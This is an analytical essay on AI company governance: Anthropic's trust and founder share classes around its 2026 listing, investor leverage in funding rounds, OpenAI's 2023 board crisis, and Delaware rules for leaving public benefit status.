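The Class F share, which gives the founders control, ends once most of them have left, according to a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz adds that the employees' Class E shares end with it. Until then, fewer founders may hold the same power. If two left and the share remained in force, three of the remaining five could decide how to vote it.

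After the Class F share ends, Anthropic will have a staggered board, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Most of America's largest companies have abandoned this takeover defence.

A staggered board would add little protection while the trust keeps its powers, because someone who bought every Class A share still couldn't elect a majority of the directors. It would matter much more if the Class T share had gone too.

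Stockholders might find this staggered board unusually hard to remove, because most of Anthropic's directors could keep their seats without stockholder votes as long as the trust elected them.

The prospectus also covers what happens if the trust no longer holds the Class T share. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. But that would leave only the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which is loose.

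### The fourth seat and the new override

Accounts differ on how freely the trust can choose its four directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says without qualification that the trust has four of the seven seats. Mowshowitz calls one of the four "trickier". The prospectus's cover says that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, which allows for an exception but doesn't define one. We can safely say that the Class T directors are a majority of the board, but not that the trust can freely choose all four.

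An exception for one seat would matter because the trust has a majority of only one. If a board committee had to consent to the trust's choice of a fourth director and rejected every candidate, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Anthropic's board was split this way in early October 2026 because one of the trust's seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. The charter let the chief executive break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

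The founders could influence the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's nominees, but it exempts companies with a controlling stockholder. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board, and the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating committee.

The override has also changed. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can now overrule the trust if employees join them. This would explain why the company gives employees a class of shares that vote only on limited matters. He reports that employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most votes have agreed to give up the most money.

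The charter Anthropic adopted in September, before the listing, had no provision letting other stockholders override the trust, according to loops. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. He assumed that the trust agreement, still unpublished on 7 October, contained an override.

Investors would need the founders even if the old 85% rule had survived the listing, because all the other stockholders together have only 49.9% of the general votes without the Class F share. The founders would need about 70% of those remaining votes to reach 85%. Under either version, the investors whom the 2023 override was meant to protect can no longer use it by themselves.

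### What lasted and what the company added

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 in what was then the largest stock market listing on record. By then it had kept some of its 2023 governance design and changed much of what surrounded it.

| Feature | 2023 design | After the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | The same, with the same public purpose |
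| Trust's directors | One of five, rising to three | Four of seven, one possibly with a condition |
| Other directors | Separate seats for common stockholders and investors | The founders' votes can decide all three |
| Override of the trust | Large majority of stockholders | Founders and employees, according to Mowshowitz |
| Founders' votes | Depended on the shares they held | 50.1% of general votes, whatever they own |
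| Staggered board | No plan announced | Begins after the founders' share ends |

The trust's right to elect a majority of the board is the clearest example of an early choice that lasted. Investors first accepted a version of it in 2021, and it has survived several funding rounds, an expansion of the board and a listing. Getting the trust's consent was one obstacle to removing it. But no stockholder has publicly tried to remove it, so its survival is only weak evidence that it would withstand determined opposition.

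Investors lost more formal power in these changes than anyone else did. They used to elect a director of their own, and enough of them could help override the trust. Buyers of Class A shares can do neither without the founders. They can't change the result of a general stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote", according to the prospectus as quoted by Protos.

The listing also made it easier for the founders to change the rest of the charter, because they now have the necessary majority of stockholder votes by themselves. The board must also approve any change, and if every seat is filled and every director votes, the founders still need the vote of at least one of the trust's directors.

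### Whether founder control strengthens the trust

The founders' share of the votes arguably strengthens the trust. Public investors may one day want to remove trustees who delay profitable products, and at most companies they could buy enough shares to try. At Anthropic they would have to win over the founders, who created the trust and say they share its purpose. The founders can also vote down a merger with a company that would abolish the trust. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Because the founders hold most of the general votes, they are much better placed to keep such a promise than managers whom investors could replace.

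The argument that founder control dilutes the trust rests on the trust's purpose. Anthropic's example in 2023 was ensuring that the company's leaders had reason to evaluate new models for catastrophic risks rather than put speed to market first. The founders are those leaders. Two of them hold the company's top jobs, and together they can fill the three board seats the trust doesn't control. If they can also overrule the trust with employees' help, they have taken back part of the power they gave away. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly criticizes the concentration of authority in a small group, but grants that founder control could protect long-term research.

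The first argument is right about disputes between the trust and investors, and the second about disputes between the trust and the founders. Anthropic described something closer to the second kind when it created the trust, so the founders' share probably makes the trust a weaker check on the company's leaders, though harder for outsiders to abolish. This should change once the Class F share ends. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left, although he sees it more as a body for good governance than for AI safety.

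The trust's directors may have helped give the founders this power. The board had to propose the charter amendment that created the Class F share. In early October the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats, and Amodei could not have broken a tie if his interest in the founders' share counted as a conflict. In that case, unless the board's membership changed before the vote, at least one of the trust's directors probably supported the amendment or declined to oppose it.

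## How growth and the need for capital reopen early bargains

Anthropic gave its founders a majority of the general votes just before it sold shares to the public, and OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control while it was looking for more money. The need for capital helps explain the timing, because a company that needs investors has to agree on terms with them, and either side can ask to change what the founders and earlier investors had agreed.

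### Every round is a negotiation

Start-ups usually raise money in rounds, and investors in each round normally get their own class of preferred stock. The company usually creates that class by amending its charter. The board and shareholders must then approve an amendment anyway, and the lawyers are already working on it, so one more change takes little extra work. Anthropic created its trust's special shares this way during its Series C round.

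*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes how control of a startup's board usually shifts from founders to investors. Founders start with every seat, and the lead investor in each large round then gets one, either because the board grows or because someone gives up a seat. After a few rounds, founders and investors often have equal numbers, with a tie-breaking director whom both accept, and investors may later have a majority. A nonprofit parent or an independent trust isn't part of this sequence, so a company that has one must persuade each new lead investor to accept it.

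Investors get much of their influence from the money they hold back. Suppose a drug-design company has cash for 18 months but needs three years to finish its product. In month 15, its investors offer to pay for the rest if the charity that appoints the directors gives up two board seats. The company can look for money elsewhere, but outsiders will wonder why its current investors, who know it best, have stopped paying. The investors can make this demand without a vote or a veto. Weiss quotes a 1990 paper by William Sahlman that calls staged investment "the key to the relationship between the entrepreneur and the venture capitalist".

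Even directors who care only about the public may give in to an investor. In Weiss's main example, such a board controls a start-up whose investor will stop funding it unless the company releases its product immediately. Waiting to add a safety feature would raise the product's value to society by 10. If the product is worth 5 without the feature, the board releases it, because closing the company would leave society with 0. Society then loses the 10 that the feature would have added. If the product is worth −5 without the feature, the board lets the company close, and society loses a product that would have been worth 5 with the feature. The threat makes no difference if the product would do harm even with the feature. Similarly, a board could give up a governance right if it thought its mission would do worse without the company.

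The example's assumptions give the investor a lot of power. The board has no other source of money, and it believes the investor would let the company close even if that meant losing everything the investor had already put in. If the safer product would still make a profit, the investor would do better to pay for it, so the threat may be a bluff. A second investor who accepts the old terms would remove the threat.

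### Dilution, with illustrative numbers

Selling new shares can also end a shareholder's majority even if nobody asked for that. Suppose a nonprofit holds 60% of a company's votes, and each funding round sells new shares that make up 15% of the enlarged company. If the nonprofit buys none of them, each round reduces its stake to 85% of what it was. After *n* rounds it holds 60% × 0.85ⁿ of the votes, which is 51% after one round and about 43% after two.

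| Rounds completed | Nonprofit's votes | Directors it would appoint under a class right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | 51% | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | 43.4% | 3 of 5 |
| 6 | 22.6% | 3 of 5 |
| 7 | 19.2% | 3 of 5 |

The nonprofit loses its majority in the second round. If the charter required 80% of the votes to change the company's mission, the nonprofit could still block a change on its own until the seventh round. If its class of shares carried the right to appoint a majority of the board, that right would last through every round.

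In May 2025, OpenAI had promised that its nonprofit would keep control but hadn't explained how. The law professor Michael Dorff said in Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* that a majority of ordinary shares would put the nonprofit in charge "at least for a while". He said a class right, which OpenAI later chose, would be more stable.

Anthropic's listing reduced its founders' stakes but preserved their joint voting majority. Each founder's stake in the Class A stock fell from about 3.6% to 3.2%, according to Financial Express. Each sold only about 1.4% of their shares, so most of the drop came from the issue of new shares. Their joint Class F share still carries 50.1% of the general votes, and their ordinary shares together carry about another 11%.

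### Growth, with illustrative numbers

Investors can also offer something in exchange for a right that dilution doesn't weaken. The company's size partly determines whether an old structure survives such offers.

Suppose a new structure would raise a company's value by 1%, and that lawyers, taxes and negotiations would cost $50 million regardless of the company's size. At a valuation of $1 billion, the gain is only $10 million, so the company keeps the old structure. The gain exceeds the cost once the valuation passes $5 billion. At $900 billion, the gain is $9 billion, or 180 times the cost.

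Suppose a founder with 10% of the stock can block the change. Ignoring the cost of restructuring, Bebchuk and Roe's blocking condition implies that she will refuse unless the gain is at least nine times her private benefits of control.

| | Company worth $1 billion | Company worth $900 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from the new structure | $10 million | $9 billion |
| Fixed cost of restructuring | $50 million | $50 million |
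| Gain the founder requires if her private benefits stay at $20 million | $180 million | $180 million |
| Gain she requires if they are always 1% of the company's value | $90 million | $81 billion |

As a company grows, a fixed cost of changing its governance becomes less of an obstacle, and a founder whose private benefits from control stay the same becomes easier to persuade. A founder whose private benefits grow with the company does not. When the company is worth $900 billion, she refuses to give up control if she values it at more than $1 billion. Someone who just enjoys running a laboratory may not value control that highly, but someone who expects control of the most capable AI systems to bring political influence might. Raising money also makes the founder harder to persuade, because each round dilutes her stake and so reduces her share of any gain from the change.

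Valuations in this industry have changed fast enough to alter how heavily a fixed cost weighs on a company. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) put Anthropic's valuation at $300 billion in December 2025. At its listing price in November 2026, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a fixed cost would have fallen to about a fifth of its earlier share of the company's value in less than a year.

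The cost of restructuring may rise as a company grows, however. In *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (2025), Levine-Schnur and Ofir study businesses that combine profit-seeking with public commitments, such as OpenAI. In their summary of the article for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), they argue that reform gets much harder once such a company has thousands of employees, a huge valuation and a partner as deeply involved as Microsoft. If the cost of change rises as fast as the company's value, growth doesn't help reformers.

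OpenAI's history only partly supports theories of path dependence. The company restructured in October 2025 at a valuation of about $500 billion, so its size had not prevented reform. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept the nonprofit in control, and their power to object did not depend on how much a restructuring would cost.

### What OpenAI's investors asked for

OpenAI justified its December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control partly by its need for money. It had raised $6.6 billion two months earlier, but wrote that it again needed more than it had imagined, and that investors wanted a more conventional structure "at this scale of capital".

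Investors had reasons to dislike the old structure. Weiss cites research by Robert Bartlett showing that 85% of start-up charters filed in 2022 followed one model form, so investors and their lawyers know what they are buying. OpenAI's profit cap was a bigger departure from the norm, because venture funds rely on a few large successes to pay for many failures. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. If eight fail, one returns $20 million and one returns $300 million, the fund gets back $320 million. If every company had capped returns at ten times the investment, the fund would get back only $120 million on the $100 million it invested.

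OpenAI's statement is weak evidence of what investors required, because its managers had their own reasons to want a simpler company. In November 2017, long before Microsoft invested, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in his diary that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The entry doesn't prove that he wanted to leave the nonprofit form, but it shows that doubts about it came before the largest investors.

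The terms of the October 2024 round are better evidence, because they made it expensive for OpenAI to keep its old structure. Engadget reports that the $6.6 billion would turn into debt if OpenAI didn't become a for-profit business within two years. Normally, when a company and its investors can't agree on a new structure, the old one stays without creating such a debt. Earlier investors also had a say. Microsoft, which had invested nearly $14 billion, had still not approved the revised plan in May 2025.

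The possible debt probably mattered less as OpenAI grew. When the company restructured, about a year before the deadline, the $6.6 billion was little more than 1% of its value, and the prospect of future funding rounds was worth far more.

The investors needed less than OpenAI's statement suggested. They got ordinary shares without a profit cap, but the nonprofit still appoints the directors. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026 despite nonprofit control, which may have lowered the price investors paid for their shares.

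### How much the companies raised

The 2025 figures in this table come from *The State of AI VC* (Cuofano, 2025), a business newsletter. In December 2025, Anthropic was raising another round, in which Microsoft and Nvidia expected to invest more than $15 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025).

| Company | Period | Amount raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
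| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion |
| OpenAI | 2025, one round | $40 billion |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion |
| Anthropic | 2025, to November | $16.5 billion |
| Anthropic | Founding to June 2026 | $141.1 billion |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | $79.4 billion from the listing and $26 billion from a private placement |

The two companies were in very different financial positions when they changed their governance. OpenAI had lost around $5 billion in 2024. If losses are a rough guide to how fast it used cash, the money it raised in October would have lasted about 16 months. Anthropic still had $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised by June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review on thezvi, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of that year. Investors therefore could not have pressured it by withholding further funding.

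### When investors compete for founders

If many investors want shares in the same few companies, the founders can set the terms. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes such a market. Private funds held $4.63 trillion of uninvested money in mid-2025, and some have little time left to invest it. In the most competitive AI deals, founders now ask for shares with ten votes each, board control that lasts even after they leave their jobs, and vetoes over future funding rounds. Such a veto strengthens a founder's position in every later negotiation.

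Founders also limit investors' vetoes. For example, investors who put in $100 million might keep the power to block a sale only if it would return less than $300 million to them. They could not block a sale that returned at least that much, even if it ended the company's independence.

Goodwin thinks founders' leverage in these companies used to peak at the stock market listing and now peaks at the first round from professional investors, or even earlier. It expects the terms agreed then to last, as founder control did at Google and Facebook. But two famous survivors don't show how often founder control lasts. The firm also has an interest in attracting founders as clients, though it says the shift is confined to a narrow part of the market and that terms favouring investors remain normal elsewhere.

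Anthropic's funding rounds were unusually large from the start. Weiss reports that it raised $124 million in its Series A, when the median for such rounds was $11 million, and $450 million in its Series C, when the median was $25 million. Investors accepted the outline of its trust in the Series A, which fits Goodwin's account of when leverage peaks.

The founders had increased their control just before the listing, but investors did not visibly resist. Anthropic had proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share but sold at $83, and it increased the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). The listing raised $81.3 billion. SpaceX, where Elon Musk has voting control, had set the previous record of $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

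Some buyers of a company's shares can't bargain over its charter. Whitehead points out that a new Nasdaq rule lets very large companies join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, down from three months. Funds that track the index must then buy the shares regardless of the charter's terms, which weakens the bargaining position of fund managers who could refuse.

Once a company is listed, it can sell more shares at the market price without negotiating its governance with each buyer, but a takeover can still threaten its mission. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call one result of this threat "amoral drift", and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains how it happens. Small shareholders may sell to a bidder whose plans they dislike, because one person's shares won't decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control then put profit first, so that no bidder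 can promise shareholders more. At Anthropic, the founders' votes and the trust's class right largely remove this threat.

Competition aside, investors may also give founders control in return for their willingness to take risks. Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that venture capitalists use their role in governance to persuade cautious founders to take large risks. A founder who fears dismissal after a failure may avoid a gamble that investors want her to take, and a promise not to replace her makes the gamble safer for her.

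Abundant capital helps whoever negotiates for the company, usually the founders and managers. It doesn't necessarily protect early arrangements, because those negotiators may want to change them, as Anthropic's founders did with the rules for overriding its trust.

### How to separate the two effects

OpenAI made concessions when it needed cash, and Anthropic's founders gained power when the company had plenty. We would expect this if scarce capital strengthens investors and abundant capital strengthens founders. But the companies differ in other ways. OpenAI's founders had no controlling block of shares to protect, and state officials limited what they could change. Anthropic's founders might have sought the same votes even if the company had had far less money.

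A better comparison would follow many companies through several funding rounds and record how many months of cash each company had left and how many investors made offers at each one. If the need for capital drives the changes, the same company should give investors more when it is short of cash and has few offers. Drafts of the agreements would also help, because they show who asked for each change and what they offered in return.

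Share prices could show whether keeping control costs founders money. If investors dislike founder control, they should offer less for shares in a company that has it than for shares in a similar company that doesn't. Anthropic's high listing price doesn't settle this, because nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company if its shares had carried equal votes.

The hardest test for Anthropic would be a large fundraising in a falling market. Hindustan Times quotes Dario Amodei as saying on the day of the listing that having stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". But Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, more than three times its June cash and November fundraising combined. Revenue may cover these commitments, but if it doesn't, Anthropic may need new investors. They could not vote away the founders'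 share of control or the trust's, but they could refuse to invest until the holders gave it up. If the holders refused and Anthropic still raised the money, that would show their control had not depended on a favorable market.

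## How staff and computing suppliers can overturn a formal arrangement

Staff who threaten to resign together may give a company only days to respond, whereas investors who refuse to pay for the next funding round usually give it months. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its most important legal power when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him agreed to leave.

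### Why a threat to leave can defeat a legal power

A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it can't make the staff stay. Much of an AI company's value depends on the people who know how to build its models and on the computers used to train those models. If the people leave and the computers belong to someone else, the board's legal powers give it little control over what made the company valuable.

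Staff rarely use this leverage because an employee who leaves alone can lose a lot of money. Suppose an engineer's shares are worth $5 million if her company survives and nothing if most of her colleagues quit, and a job elsewhere is worth $2 million to her. She does best financially by doing what she expects most of them to do, so a whole staff can be unhappy for years without anyone leaving. If a rival offers to hire everyone and match their shares, she can get $5 million there too. She can then threaten to leave without risking any money, and she knows her colleagues can do the same.

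Four conditions make the threat stronger, and OpenAI met all of them in 2023:

- Scarce skills. The market for AI developers was booming, so staff could find other jobs and the board could not easily replace them.
- A pending share sale. OpenAI's staff were about to sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, which would have brought key employees over $10 million each, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*.
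- A rival offer. Microsoft said it would hire everyone.
- One dominant supplier. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts.

### The removal and the reversal

Four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors without shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he quit the company within hours.

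Microsoft learned of the decision from Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The latest batch of documents is a partial record that supports Musk's case.

Testimony at the 2026 trial gave more detail about the directors' reasons. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for them of a "consistent pattern of lying" (RTÉ). McCauley described resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff (Piedmont Exedra). She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had offered little justification (Quartz, 2026).

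An independent review later concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. However, two of the directors who replaced the old board oversaw it, and Fried and Reiter think safety concerns played some part.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, mostly to match pay and shares that staff had not yet fully earned. That is about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced he was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues.

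On Monday OpenAI's staff circulated a letter to the board. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. They added that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit*.

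By late afternoon 738 people had signed, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported 747 signatures by the end of the day, or 97% of the staff. The Associated Press could not confirm that all the signatures came from employees (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Sutskever and Murati both signed.

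On Tuesday Altman and Microsoft's executives exchanged messages about who should join the board. Nadella said "No" to one candidate, and Kevin Scott, his technology chief, said "Strong strong no" to another. But Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to let him decide Altman's future.

OpenAI announced Altman's return that night, and he formally resumed office on 29 November (Fortune, 2023). *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* (Altman and Taylor) includes his message telling staff that "we didn't lose a single employee".

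### New people under the same legal control

| | Before 17 November 2023 | After 29 November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Altman | Altman |
| Directors | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner | Bret Taylor (chair), Summers and D'Angelo |
| Microsoft's place on the board | None | Non-voting observer |
| Who controlled the business | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board |
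| Microsoft's veto over changes to the company's structure | Yes | Yes |

The veto in the last row dated from Microsoft's first investment in 2019. Major decisions, such as a merger or a new structure, needed approval from investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. But it had no vote on who ran the company, so to bring Altman back it had to rely on what it could offer his staff.

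The nonprofit's legal control still mattered during the crisis. Nobody could vote the directors out, so they had to agree to resign and accept their successors, which gave them some say in the settlement. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into his dismissal and stayed off the board until March 2024. The nonprofit's control also outlasted Microsoft's new observer seat, which Microsoft gave up in July 2024 because of antitrust concerns. Stokel-Walker reports that the nonprofit could still appoint and remove every director of the business in November 2026.

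### Amoral drift and the superstakeholder

In Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift, the pressure on a company to abandon its social purpose comes from shareholders, who may accept a takeover bid from someone whose plans would do harm. A small shareholder sells if

G > p × D

where G is their gain, D is what they would pay to prevent the harm and p is the chance that their shares decide the result. Suppose someone would gain $1,000 by selling to a bidder who plans to pollute a river, and would pay $5,000 to protect it. If their shares decide the result one time in a thousand, the harm counts for only $5, and they sell.

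Directors may put profit first even without a bidder, because many believe the law requires them to maximise it. Hart and Zingales suggest giving more power to the board or to a controlling shareholder.

OpenAI and Anthropic both protected their boards from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this left their missions exposed to "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who both have a large stake in future profits and provide something the company can't do without. Staff on a plain salary often prefer a cautious employer, since they could lose their jobs if a risky plan fails and would gain little if it succeeds. Start-ups short of cash pay partly in shares, which gives staff a reason to favour the risk.

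Microsoft fits this description too. Its planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion in returns on its OpenAI investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Murati's notes from 2022 are better evidence of drift than the crisis, because they show the company's priorities changing without anyone threatening the board. She recorded that the goal people at OpenAI cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's leaders wanted to see that figure before investing again.

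The chapter proposes paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals, but acknowledges that safety is hard to measure and that some dangers may appear only decades later. Another proposal is to raise money through bonds that the company doesn't have to repay if it achieves its social goals. The company could then pay staff and suppliers in cash, but few investors want such bonds.

### Whether money explains the letter

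The staff certainly had money at stake. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of the planned share sale and considering valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. (The chapter calls this a rise of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.)

However, we can't infer from the letter how much the money mattered, because 97% of the company signed, whether their holdings were large or small. People could also sign without approving of Altman. Murati testified that he was "creating chaos" and sometimes deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* quotes Sutskever as saying of the company, "I didn't want it to be destroyed". Records of who signed first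 and how many shares each of them held would be more informative.

The directors also made mistakes that another board could avoid. They didn't publicly explain what Altman had been dishonest about. Nadella, who testified that he "never got clarity" on this, called the dismissal "amateur city". McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup". If the directors had shown staff the evidence Sutskever had collected, some might have taken their side, so we can't conclude that a better-prepared board would also have lost.

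### Staff who defend a mission, and suppliers who compete

Staff could use the same leverage to protect a company's mission. If a board closed the company's safety teams and nearly all the staff threatened to leave, the board would be in as much trouble as OpenAI's directors were. But this works only if most of the staff care enough to act together, and at OpenAI the people most concerned about safety left separately.

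Three departures from OpenAI removed people who might have joined a later protest. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for advanced AI, left after learning at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team. She testified that the new directors lacked the "same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, left to start competing companies.

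Anthropic has tried to give its staff reasons to act other than personal gain. Its employees have some votes, most of which go to people who have pledged shares to charity. These employees have less personal wealth at stake, although their charities would still benefit from higher profits.

OpenAI's early history supports the idea that a supplier has less leverage when a company has others to turn to. In 2016 OpenAI rented computing from Amazon, and Altman used the end of that contract to negotiate $50 million of computing from Microsoft. When Microsoft found OpenAI's next large project too expensive, Google supplied the computing instead. OpenAI became dependent on Microsoft only after 2019, when it gave Microsoft exclusive rights to provide its computing in exchange for investment. It has since added Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google as suppliers, according to Storyboard18's *Leaked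 papers reveal scale of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft*. If five suppliers each provided a fifth of its computing, losing one would slow its work but not stop it.

But having more computing suppliers might not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023. GeekWire reports no threat from Microsoft to cut off the servers, and Microsoft publicly reaffirmed the partnership on the day the board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft's most effective move was to offer all of OpenAI's staff jobs, which any sufficiently rich competitor could have done. Non-voting shares, such as those Google and Amazon hold in Anthropic, don't prevent this kind of pressure. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had "Zero voting rights" at OpenAI.

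Staff could lose leverage as AI systems do more of the research, but there is little evidence on this so far. A January 2026 news report that Fried and Reiter cite described a "cutthroat struggle" for AI talent, so the best researchers could evidently still choose where to work. Competition for them doesn't show whether a company could manage without most of its staff. Suppose AI systems do 80% of a laboratory's work. The company may cope if the people who leave did only the other 20%, but it may have to stop if they also directed and checked the AI systems. Computing suppliers would gain leverage in both cases, because the company would rely on their machines for work that people used to do.

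### Whether the crisis was a critical juncture

Whether November 2023 was a critical juncture depends on the outcome we choose. The table shows the probability jump for each outcome, from its lowest chance before or during the crisis to its chance afterwards. These probabilities are rough guesses. The crisis lasted four days and each outcome is for a year later, November 2024, so the temporal leverage is about 90 in every row.

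| Outcome a year later | Chance before | Lowest chance | Chance after | Jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman is chief executive | 90% | 15% | 90% | 75 points |
| The four directors have lost their majority | 20% | 20% | 99% | 79 points |
| The nonprofit has the legal right to control the business | 95% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| The nonprofit controls a business that has kept most of its staff | 95% | 40% | 95% | 55 points |

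The crisis was a critical juncture for OpenAI's leadership and board, but not for its legal structure. The letter's signatories wanted different directors but did not demand an end to the nonprofit's control.

The last row describes an outcome that nearly happened. The directors could have refused to give way, and at least one of them took the possibility seriously. Fried and Reiter quote an exchange in which a senior manager protested that the directors could not let the company die, and a director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". If the staff had then gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have kept its legal powers over a company with almost no employees, and the attorneys general would have had far less to protect in 2025. By giving up their seats, the directors kept the nonprofit in control of a working business.

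## How companies leave a legal form by conversion, merger or relocation

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Four months later, Microsoft hired nearly everyone at another start-up, Inflection, without acquiring the company. A business can also leave its founding legal form by dropping public benefit status, merging into another company or moving its incorporation to another state.

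| Exit | Who must agree under Delaware law | What happens to the old rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropping public benefit status | The board and a majority of the voting stock | The public purpose leaves the charter |
| Merging into another company | Both boards and a majority of the absorbed company's voting stock | The buyer's charter usually replaces them |
| Moving to another state | The board and a majority of the voting stock | The charter can stay much the same, but another state's law governs it |
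| Selling staff and licences | Each employee who moves, and the company for the licence | They stay with the company that is left |

A charter can require more than these minimums, and founders who rely on a class right may need it to. When a class can vote on charter amendments that harm it, courts don't automatically let it vote on a merger with the same effect, so the charter has to mention mergers as well. OpenAI's terms address this by requiring the OpenAI Foundation to approve a sale of the company.

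### How Delaware lowered the vote

Delaware's 2013 statute made it very hard for an existing company to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and fairly hard to stop being one. Becoming a PBC required approval from 90% of each class of shares, and giving up the status required two-thirds. Shares that normally carried no vote counted in both cases. Shareholders who opposed becoming a PBC could also demand cash for their shares.

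In 2015 Delaware's legislature lowered the vote needed to become a public benefit corporation to two-thirds of the voting stock, and it ended the right of dissenting stockholders at listed companies to be paid cash for their shares, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The same act loosened the limits on leaving that form, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Amendments to the DGCL* (2015). From 1 August 2015, when the act took effect, approval by two-thirds of the voting stock was enough to enter or leave.

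The present rule comes from the Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020), which the governor signed on 16 July. It lowered the vote needed to enter or leave the public benefit corporation form, whether by charter amendment or by merger, from two-thirds to a majority. It also abolished the special cash right for companies entering. The House passed it by 40 votes to 1 and the Senate by 21 to 0. Bebchuk and Roe would expect the people whom a law protects to lobby for it, but the two-thirds rule mainly protected minority shareholders and the scattered beneficiaries of public purposes, who probably could not organise.

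The change from a two-thirds vote to a simple majority matters most when founders hold between half and two-thirds of the votes. Anthropic's founders hold about 61% of the general votes, counting their ordinary shares. Under the two-thirds rule, they would have needed roughly one in seven of the remaining votes to end the company's PBC status. Now they need none, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. As with any charter amendment, they would still normally need the vote of at least one of the trust's directors.

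### xAI's path into SpaceX

xAI has left its legal form twice. Nevada's records, in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), give 9 March 2023 as the formation date of X.AI Corp. It incorporated as a benefit corporation that promised "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

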